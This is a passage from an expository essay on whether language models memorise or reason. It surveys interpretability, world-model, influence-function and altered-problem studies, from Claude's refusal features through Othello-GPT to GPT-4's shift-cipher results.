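Dietterich complained that a language model, unlike a database, cannot report that an entry is missing. Claude has a mechanism that partly does this. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features that favour declining to answer and are active by default when someone asks the assistant a question. Other features respond to names the model knows and suppress the first group.

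When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-name features activate, the refusal features turn off, and the model answers "basketball". When it is asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the refusal features stay on and it replies that it doesn't know. The researchers could make it claim that Batkin plays chess by artificially activating the known-name features.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper that he did not write. It apparently recognised his name, which suppressed the refusal, but could not recall any of his papers and gave a plausible one instead. The mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model has learned a particular fact about that person. We therefore expect false answers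 to be especially common about people who are well known enough for the model to recognise their names, but not for it to have learned the detail in question.

This is consistent with both accounts. A library has a catalogue separate from its books, and a mistake in the catalogue sends readers to an empty shelf. But a purely statistical blur, as in Chiang's JPEG, would have no such check, so his analogy misses part of how a post-trained assistant works.

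The attribution graphs have serious limits. They describe the substitute network, which only approximates the real one, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions are stronger evidence than the graphs because they test the model directly. But outsiders can't repeat them on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters.

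### Removing the parts that few inputs use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorised text from general abilities across a whole model, rather than trace a few prompts in detail. They measured *curvature*, which is how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move slightly in a particular direction. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many parameters at once.

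If a network has memorised a passage, small changes to its weights in certain directions ruin the recitation, so the loss on that passage has high curvature in those directions. Different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 passages, and another has a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for the rest. Averaged over all the passages, the first direction has a curvature of 1 and the second only 0.1. Directions with high average curvature are therefore the ones that many inputs share, and those with low average curvature affect few inputs or none.

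Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. An exact calculation would need an impractically large table, with an entry for every pair of parameters, so they used a standard approximation called K-FAC. They then split the feed-forward matrices into components, ordered by curvature. In three of the model's 32 layers, they edited two of the matrices, keeping the highest-curvature components that together accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature and deleting the rest.

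The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the edit. For recitation, it gives the percentage of passages the model completed word for word.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
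| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact in the prompt | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Logical deduction with seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 |

Recitation almost disappeared. Recall of facts and arithmetic declined less, and the model did about as well as before on logic puzzles and on questions whose answers were in the prompt. Recall declined less for facts that are common in text than for rare ones. The model's accuracy in naming the largest city of a country or the lead singer of a band hardly changed, but its accuracy in naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent. Presumably many passages in the sample involve the common facts, so the directions that support them have higher average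 curvature.

In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model set up the problem exactly as the original model had and correctly found 80 and 160. It then wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260. It still used the right method but could no longer do the final addition reliably.

This result is awkward for anyone who treats arithmetic as the standard example of a procedure, as Chiang did with his calculator. In this model, arithmetic relies on parts of the network that behave more like those used for memorised text than those used for logical reasoning. The network may have memorised many small sums, or it may have a real method for adding that needs precise, specialised parts that other tasks do not use. Merullo and colleagues say that their results do not show which explanation is right.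 Few inputs depend on a direction with low average curvature, but such a direction does not always store memorised data.

The edit also made the model's predictions of ordinary text worse, by about a quarter of a bit per token. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the memorised passages are gone for good, because further training might bring them back. They chose which layers to edit by testing the effect on memorised passages, but they measured recitation on passages not used in that search. Still, removing much of what the model uses for recitation left its logical reasoning almost intact, so no single store in this model supports everything it does.

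### Memorised exceptions to a rule

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that a network's machinery for memory and for reasoning is closely entangled. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers and gave 5 per cent of them wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). Random errors follow no rule, so the network could fit these examples only by memorising them.

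At first, the network gave the correct sum for nearly all the examples with wrong answers, even though it had never seen those correct sums in training. It later learned the wrong answers and reproduced nearly all of them, while still adding new numbers almost perfectly.

The researchers then checked what the network was computing when it gave a memorised wrong answer. They converted its internal numbers at each layer into a prediction of the answer's first digit. At an intermediate layer, the prediction matched the correct sum in about half the cases and the memorised answer in a tenth. By the final layer, it matched the memorised answer almost every time, so the network was partly working out the right answer before replacing it.

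A second network learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" It too had to memorise some wrong answers. When the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the network's internal numbers, it also became worse at giving these memorised answers, which suggests that it had not simply tied each one to the wording of the question. The circuit for memorised answers contained nearly all of the circuit for correct ones, plus some extra parts.

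In the addition network, those extra parts were small adjustments to units that already helped with addition. One unit was active for most sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. After the network memorised the false equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the unit was almost inactive for that one problem, though its overall pattern of activity hardly changed.

This can be true even though Merullo and colleagues removed memorised text without much harm to reasoning, because the general machinery need not depend on memorisation. If memorisation uses that machinery plus some additions, removing the additions should stop the recitation and leave the general ability intact. Du and colleagues saw this when they replaced the activity in the upper feed-forward layers of the addition network with activity from before it had memorised the errors. The memorised answers mostly disappeared, and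 accuracy on new sums was perfect.

The two studies also concern different kinds of memory. A wrong sum is an exception to a rule the network knows, so it makes sense to store it as a correction. No rule produces a line from a novel, although a network can use its knowledge of English to help store one. Du and colleagues used tiny networks with at most eight layers and did not study models that write out their reasoning. Their results show that a network can use a general procedure to help it recite, but not how a large model stores most of its memorised text.

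Other researchers have proposed that a single direction in a network's internal activity distinguishes reasoning from recall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found one in a model with 0.6 billion parameters that almost perfectly separated mathematical from trivia questions in a set of 400. But a simple classifier given only the words in the questions was right 96 per cent of the time, so the direction may mostly reflect how people phrase the two kinds of question. The direction also changed considerably when the model was trained with rewards for correct answers. This is much weaker evidence than an intervention that disables one ability and leaves another intact.

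### A workspace for concepts the model can report

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported an intervention of that kind in Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory of the human brain. Most of what the brain does, such as adjusting posture, is automatic, but people can describe some of it and use it to reason deliberately. According to *global workspace* theory, this happens when information enters a shared system that makes it available to many other processes.

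The researchers, again at Anthropic, built a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for something similar. According to Bownds (2026) in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the tool measures how a pattern of internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. It picks out concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. The researchers call the set of these representations the J-space and found it in a band of intermediate layers.

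*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a post summarising the findings, explains that once the concept of France, for example, is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what the post calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". According to the post, the model does not need the J-space for fluent speech, correct grammar or the recall of simple facts.

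The edit by Merullo and colleagues had roughly the opposite effect. It damaged recall and left logical reasoning mostly intact, whereas blocking the J-space damaged more complex thinking and left simple recall intact. When one patient has lost only the first of two abilities and another has lost only the second, neuropsychologists take this as evidence that the abilities depend on partly different systems. The comparison is looser here because the two teams used different models, methods and tests, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the view that everything a language model does is one kind of retrieval.

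The finding does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences, as Hugging Face's explanation of the method, *J-Space*, notes. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory for the human brain, discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and Anthropic's team revised the report partly in response to their questions (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). This scrutiny was useful, but it was not an independent replication.

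This result is more relevant to belief than to goals. A belief should be usable in many different inferences, as the concept of France is here. But a concept can be available for many uses without the model trying to bring anything about, so a workspace does not give a model goals. The workspace can also only help with information that has reached it, so it would not by itself fix the reversal curse.

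## Whether models learn the workings of artificial worlds

A network that predicts legal moves in a board game may have stored many games, or it may keep track of the board and apply the rules. It is hard to tell which with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the rules of everything people write about. Researchers therefore train networks on sequences from artificial worlds, such as games and street maps, where they can calculate the true state at every step. They then look for a *world model*. Millière and Buckner define this, in its weakest sense, as an internal representation that mirrors the structure of the network's environment and that the network uses to produce its output.

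### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc. The researchers gave it no rules and no information about which squares are next to each other. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time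 and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network.

To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with the move C5, which left out a quarter of all possible games. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on ordinary test games. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that the network could not merely be stitching together sequences from its training data. The network also has only 25 million parameters, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 4.5 bits for each training game, far too few to record a game of up to 60 moves.

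Li and colleagues then trained classifiers to read the board from the network's internal numbers. The best was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for classifiers applied to an untrained network. These classifiers were small neural networks, because simpler linear ones did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear classifiers did badly because they looked for black, white and empty squares. Such classifiers were right about 75 per cent of the time, but those that looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent. The network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, which is simpler than recording its colour because both players follow the same rules.

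A classifier can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's representation of the board. They adjusted its internal numbers until the classifier's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Without the adjustment, the average would have been 2.68. Nanda and colleagues reduced it to 0.10 simply by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's internal numbers.

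The method worked even on boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This result is the hardest to explain as retrieval because those positions could not have appeared in the training games.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven also learned the layout of the Othello board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy on a test that used no labelled examples.

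### Good directions from an inconsistent map

Legal moves are sometimes weak evidence that a network keeps track of anything. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move on more than 99 per cent of boards.

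They therefore proposed stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, a network with a correct world model must treat exactly the same continuations as legal after both. If the sequences lead to different states, it must treat some continuation, possibly many steps long, as legal after one but not the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and then the compass directions. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on "noisy" shortest routes, which they calculated after randomly altering street lengths, and a third on random walks.

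All three networks produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new trips, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Linear classifiers identified the current intersection from the networks' internal numbers with at least 91 per cent accuracy. But when two routes led to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the networks often allowed different continuations after each.

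The table shows how often they allowed the same ones, and how often they still produced a valid route when the researchers forced detours. At each step, with the probability shown, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Same continuations allowed (%) | Valid, no detours (%) | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
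|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | 31 million | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

Vafa and colleagues also wrote a program to draw the map that each network's routes implied. It started from the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not explain a route without one. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets with impossible directions and many that would need flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the program drew a map much closer to the real one, so occasional slips do not account for the false streets.

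A driver with an accurate map can recover from a wrong turn, whatever routes they have driven before. The network trained on shortest routes could not recover from wrong turns, which never appeared in its training data. The network trained on random walks had a flawed map too, but its training data included many more kinds of route, and it handled most detours.

The same pattern appeared in Othello. The Othello-GPT model trained on random games did well on the stricter tests and produced nearly perfect games despite forced moves. The model trained on championship games usually treated two openings as different even when they led to the same board, and it failed as soon as the researchers forced a move. It had also trained on far fewer games, so either the variety or the number of games could explain the gap. The taxi results suggest that variety matters more, because the network trained on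 noisy shortest routes saw ten times as many routes as the one trained on shortest routes but handled detours no better.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, GPT-4 accepted the same further clues after both sets only 21 per cent of the time. These tests are more direct evidence about language models than the taxi study, but the models date from 2024 or earlier.

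### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. The force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

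Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1 per cent of the true values as examples. Its predictions for the remaining forces were poor.

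In a larger version, the researchers fine-tuned the network on the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

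A search program will find some formula for any set of bad predictions, and probably a different one for each sample, so the five formulas do not show that the network contains five laws of gravity. The experiment does show that learning to predict orbits did not prepare the network to predict forces. But the orbits could be predicted from Kepler's geometry, without learning about forces, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other and every planet followed an ellipse.

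Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) attribute part of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. Even after training, a linear formula could only roughly recover the coordinates from the tokens' internal representations (R² = 0.86).

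Liu and colleagues instead gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the coordinates in training so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors. When a network received the last 100 positions, linear formulas could recover the shape and orientation of the ellipse from its internal numbers almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). When it received only two positions, the formulas could recover the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

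Newton's method needs only two positions because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and acceleration is force divided by mass. With only two positions available, the most direct way to predict the next is to compute something close to the force. So the researchers supplied part of the physics when they chose how much the network could see. Their evidence is also weaker than the Othello interventions, because a readable force is not necessarily one that the network uses.

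The network given up to 100 positions made better predictions, since fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues describe this as curve fitting, not scientific understanding. But a single geometric rule that covers every orbit in the data is still a coherent model of that world, even if it leaves out forces. The original negative result therefore depends partly on the encoding and partly on which world model the researchers were looking for.

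### Many local rules

Both the successes and the failures may arise because a network learns many local rules, each covering a common kind of case, and adds up their results. Millière and Buckner cite a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that described Othello-GPT this way, as a "bag of heuristics" that are independent of each other and sometimes conflict.

Nanda and colleagues found some support for this. If Othello-GPT always worked out the board first and then the legal moves, the correct board would appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of a game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that late in the game the network may use shortcuts, such as checking what surrounds an empty square. Changing the represented board still changed the predicted moves at that stage, so the network seems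 to use both the board and shortcuts.

An Othello experiment in the orbit study supports the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba, a network with a different design, to reproduce the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one, so it had recovered enough of the board to choose a move.

Local rules can also explain why Othello-GPT handled impossible boards. No game leads to such a board, but each line of discs on it may look ordinary, and whether a move is legal depends only on the lines through the square being played. The taxi networks could have learned similar rules for common stretches of a route. A detour would then lead to places where they had no reliable rule, or where their rules conflicted.

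This flexibility is also a weakness, because some set of local rules would fit almost any mixture of success and failure. To confirm the explanation, researchers would have to identify the rules inside a network and use them to predict its mistakes. There is also no sharp boundary between many rules that nearly always agree and a single model of the world.

Local rules do not clearly favour either account of language models. They are small procedures that work on games the network has never seen, which supports the reasoning claim and counts against a store of whole sequences. But they can fail on games unlike those in the training data, as the knowledge-store account predicts. The accounts therefore differ mainly over how widely the rules should work, and in these experiments that depended heavily on the training data. Text resembles championship games in that people write most of it for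 a purpose, but it is far more varied, so we can't tell from these experiments how far a language model's rules will extend.

These findings do not support the claim about goals. Millière and Buckner describe a more demanding kind of world model that a system can use to simulate possible futures and choose between them. They find no evidence that Othello-GPT simulates future moves to find a way to win. The version trained on random games was rewarded only for predicting legal moves, so its training did not encourage this.

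## Tracing answers back to training documents

Researchers who train a network on Othello games know which games it has seen, but the training text of a large language model can run to trillions of tokens, too many for anyone to read to check whether an answer was already there. Anyone who has the text and the model's parameters can still estimate which documents made a particular answer more likely. Those documents should contain the answer if the model retrieved it, or explain or use the method if the model learned one.

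### How influence functions work

The exact way to measure a document's influence on an answer is to remove the document, retrain the model from scratch, and see how much the answer's probability changes. Testing a million documents individually this way would take a million training runs.

An *influence function* replaces the retraining with a calculation on the finished model. Suppose one document had counted slightly more in training. The parameters would have ended up in a slightly different place, and the answer would have been slightly more or less likely. The calculation estimates this in three steps:

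1. Find the document's gradient, a list of how quickly its log-probability rises as each parameter increases.
2. Divide by H, the curvature of the average training loss. Where the curvature is high, the rest of the training text holds the parameters in place, so one document can't shift them far.
3. Multiply by the answer's gradient to turn the shift in the parameters into a change in the answer's log-probability.

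In symbols, with g for a gradient,

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document).

In a model with a single parameter, if the document's gradient is 2, the answer's gradient is 3 and the curvature is 10, the influence is 3 × 2 / 10 = 0.6. Adding 0.01 to the document's weight would raise the answer's log-probability by about 0.006. Influence is negative when a document makes the answer less likely.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H is a table with 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use an approximation called EK-FAC, which refines the method Merullo and colleagues used to measure curvature for their edit. Even with EK-FAC, they must compute a separate gradient for every document, so ranking the entire pretraining text for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining did.

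### Facts and sums

The main study of this kind on reasoning is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from the pretraining text. For each model they wrote 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions, then ranked all documents by their influence on each response, including its chain of thought. The reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and slopes of lines for both. The researchers chose problem types that the models got right at least 80 per cent of the time.

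They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. For factual questions, they found the answer 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one, which had more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, they accepted an answer even if its steps came from separate documents, but they found only two for the smaller model and none for the larger. (The paper also gives the smaller model's result as 7.4 per cent, although two out of 40 is 5 per cent.)

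The answers to the reasoning questions may be missing from the top 500 documents because the sample did not contain them. For arithmetic, this is at most part of the explanation, because Ruis and colleagues searched the wider sample and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 questions in documents outside the top 500. For slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps, so we can infer less from the missing answers to those problems.

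Two highly ranked documents illustrate the difference. When the smaller model named the world's tallest mountain, the most influential document was a trivia list that included the question and its answer. When the model calculated (5 − 3) × 12, the second most influential document was a worksheet on the order of operations. One exercise on the worksheet included 5 − 3, but the worksheet was also among the top ten documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so it probably mattered mostly because it showed how to work through brackets.

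### One slope question

In one question, the larger model had to find the slope of the line through the points (94, 62) and (95, 19). It wrote that the slope is the change in y divided by the change in x, substituted the numbers to get (19 − 62) / (95 − 94), and answered −43. In another question, with the points (90, 20) and (94, 64), it followed the same steps and got 44 / 4 = 11.

Across all 5 million documents, the influence scores for these two responses had a correlation of 0.89, so the documents that helped the model write one response mostly helped it write the other, although the answers were different. The most influential documents for slope questions included a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) and a multiple-choice question whose correct option was the same formula. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions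 with the larger model and for 16 of them with the smaller model.

The two responses also had almost identical wording and layout, which could produce a high correlation without any shared method. To check this, Ruis and colleagues added control questions that looked similar but required no calculation, such as one that gave the slope of a line and then asked for it. For the smaller model, the correlation between influence scores averaged 0.32 for pairs of slope questions, but only 0.05 between slope questions and that control. Layout still had some effect. In one pair of slope responses with the same answer but different line breaks, the correlation was 0.55.

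The result holds better for some tasks than for others. In the larger model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions were more highly correlated than any slope question was with a question of another kind. Only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear equations passed the same test, and the researchers conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation there. Factual questions had average correlations of 0.06 and 0.03 in the two models, as we would expect if each fact depends on its own documents.

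### How reliable the estimates are

The study covers only simple arithmetic and algebra, and its sample is a small part of the pretraining text, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant and because subtracting small numbers should not require rare documents. The calculation also covers only the feed-forward layers, treats attention as fixed and ignores fine-tuning data.

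Another limit is that influence functions estimate changes in likelihood, not accuracy. A document could make a response more likely by encouraging its format, without making the answer more accurate. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. When they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and repeated the fine-tuning, the model got 38 per cent of the questions right, compared with 57 per cent when they removed 2,000 at random. So the scores identify examples that affect accuracy, at least in fine-tuning. The same check on pretraining data would require an enormous amount of computation for a model this size, and the researchers leave it to future work.

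Two of the other findings are harder to interpret. The researchers had suggested that a model using a general method would draw a little from many documents, while one retrieving an answer would depend heavily on a few. Individual documents did usually influence reasoning less than facts. But for the larger model, the influence on reasoning was more concentrated in the top-ranked documents, contrary to what one might expect. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggest that a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it. The two models' influence scores for the same question were also almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02, even though both had trained on the same data. The researchers take this to mean that larger models rely on different documents, but noisy estimates could also explain it.

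Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions against retraining, using much smaller models. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. They looked at the facts that only the first model had learned. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, an average of 19 per cent mentioned both halves and 66 per cent mentioned only one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

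Influence functions did better on some points of grammar, and many of the other sentences they ranked highly were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help with "the boy hurt himself". But the method assumes that training has continued until the loss can't fall any further, which is rarely true of neural networks, and it can miss the combined effect of many documents. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of reweighting or removing data.

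The first model correctly answered questions on about 660 of the facts that Wikipedia covered well, and the retrained model still got about 400 of those right. The filter may have missed some sentences stating these facts, and the test was multiple-choice, so a model could do well by favouring common answers. Even so, a model can apparently get some facts right without training on a sentence that states them, which makes the contrast between recalling facts and reasoning less sharp than the Cohere study suggests.

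### Searching the training text directly

A simpler approach is to compare a model's output with the training text. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) did this by counting pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer. For example, if "capital of Belgium" appears in 1,000 documents and "Brussels" appears in 600 of those, the training text gives "Brussels" a probability of 0.6. The researchers calculated this probability for many pairs and called its rank correlation with the model's own probabilities *distributional memorisation*.

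They mainly tested Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training text is public. On trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 for three-word phrases and rose with model size. On questions requiring specialised knowledge, it was above 0.25 but fell as models grew. It was not statistically significant for translation or the GSM8K word problems.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models memorise for trivia and generalise for reasoning. The claim about trivia is convincing, but their evidence about reasoning is weak because they define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation. A model that guessed at random would count as generalising, and the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the GSM8K problems. Counting phrases also can't detect a document that teaches the right method in different words.

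OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for exact matches instead (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds using an alphabetical index of every position in the training text. It finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the training text, keeps those least likely to match by chance, and shows the documents they appear in. Unlike the influence study, it covers all of the model's training data, including post-training data.

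In one example, an OLMo model solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One step of its solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in the model's post-training data. Ruis and colleagues looked for this kind of match and rarely found it. The match does not show that the model copied the step, since anyone who applied the standard formula would write the same line. Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause of the output.

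Exact matching also misses sources that differ in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace had trouble tracing anything longer than about 15 tokens in code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace would probably also miss the JavaScript function for slopes, which shares almost no wording with the model's response. Influence functions can find such documents, but only by estimation and only in a sample of the text.

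### Harder problems and training with rewards

Attribution is more complicated for models trained with rewards, because they learn from their own attempts at a problem as well as from documents. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes this stage as a critical gap in attribution research. Its method scores the influence of each attempt and uses the scores to filter out attempts with spurious reasoning, which can reach the right answer by accident. A model may therefore have learned a step from text it wrote itself, which can be traced to human authors only through pretraining.

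Training experiments provide less direct evidence about where harder reasoning comes from. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards on problems from one of four fields. Whichever field they chose, including puzzles, the model's score on a competition mathematics test rose by about 20 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining. It improved on logic problems and puzzles mainly when it trained on problems of the same kind, so the rewards did not produce a general ability to reason.

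*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The solutions contained little knowledge about any other subject, but larger models transferred more of what they learned to other fields. The results suggest that a procedure's structure can matter more for transfer than its subject matter. This is consistent with the influence of worked examples on slope questions, although neither experiment traced individual answers to documents.

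### What traceability shows

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi write that someone with access to a model and its training text can trace the model's output back to individual texts and their authors. They use this to support the cultural-technology view, which holds that a model connects its users with the people who wrote its training text.

Current methods can't reliably trace an answer back to the training documents that caused it. Influence functions give uncertain estimates, usually for a sample of the documents, and text matching does not show what caused an answer. Different methods can also point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about where an output came from.

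Even perfect tracing would not show that a model is a knowledge store. With enough information, we could trace a student's slope calculation to the teacher and textbook that taught the method, but we would not conclude that the student had looked up the answer. Traceability supports the claim that models depend on other people's writing, but a system that reasons would depend on it too. To tell the two accounts apart, we need to know what the influential documents contain. They contained the answer to many factual questions, as the knowledge-store account predicts, but for slope questions they contained the method, which the model still had to apply to new numbers.

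The model may well retrieve the method and fill in the numbers, as a defender of the knowledge-store account could argue. But filling in the numbers means computing a result the model had not stored, which is all the reasoning claim requires. This is a modest kind of reasoning, because each slope question needs one standard formula that many documents explain. Success on these questions therefore does not show that a model can choose or combine methods for a problem unlike those it has seen.

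## Tests with altered and unseen problems

To test whether a language model has memorised answers or learned a method, researchers take a problem it can solve and change it so that only the method still helps. They then measure how far accuracy falls. In the same way, changing the numbers in last year's exam would make students who memorised the answers fail but have little effect on those who learned the method.

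Comparing a model's scores on original and altered problems is fair only if the altered ones are no harder for someone who knows the method, since larger numbers or extra steps would cause a reasoner to make more mistakes too. Most drops in accuracy are also partial. If a model's score drops from 90 per cent to 70, familiarity with the original problems was helping it, but it still solved most of the altered ones without that help.

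### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The decoding method is the same for every shift and message. But some shifts are much more common on the Web than others. People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and few people have any reason to use a shift of 2.

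In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet by the same number of places, from 1 to 25. They told it the shift each time and gave it an example. It decoded 82 per cent of the messages with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 (the one Julius Caesar used) and at least half with a shift of 13. With every other shift it decoded less than 3 per cent. It decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" correctly from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 2 it produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

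The content of the message mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and 13 per cent of the time when it was something like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message).

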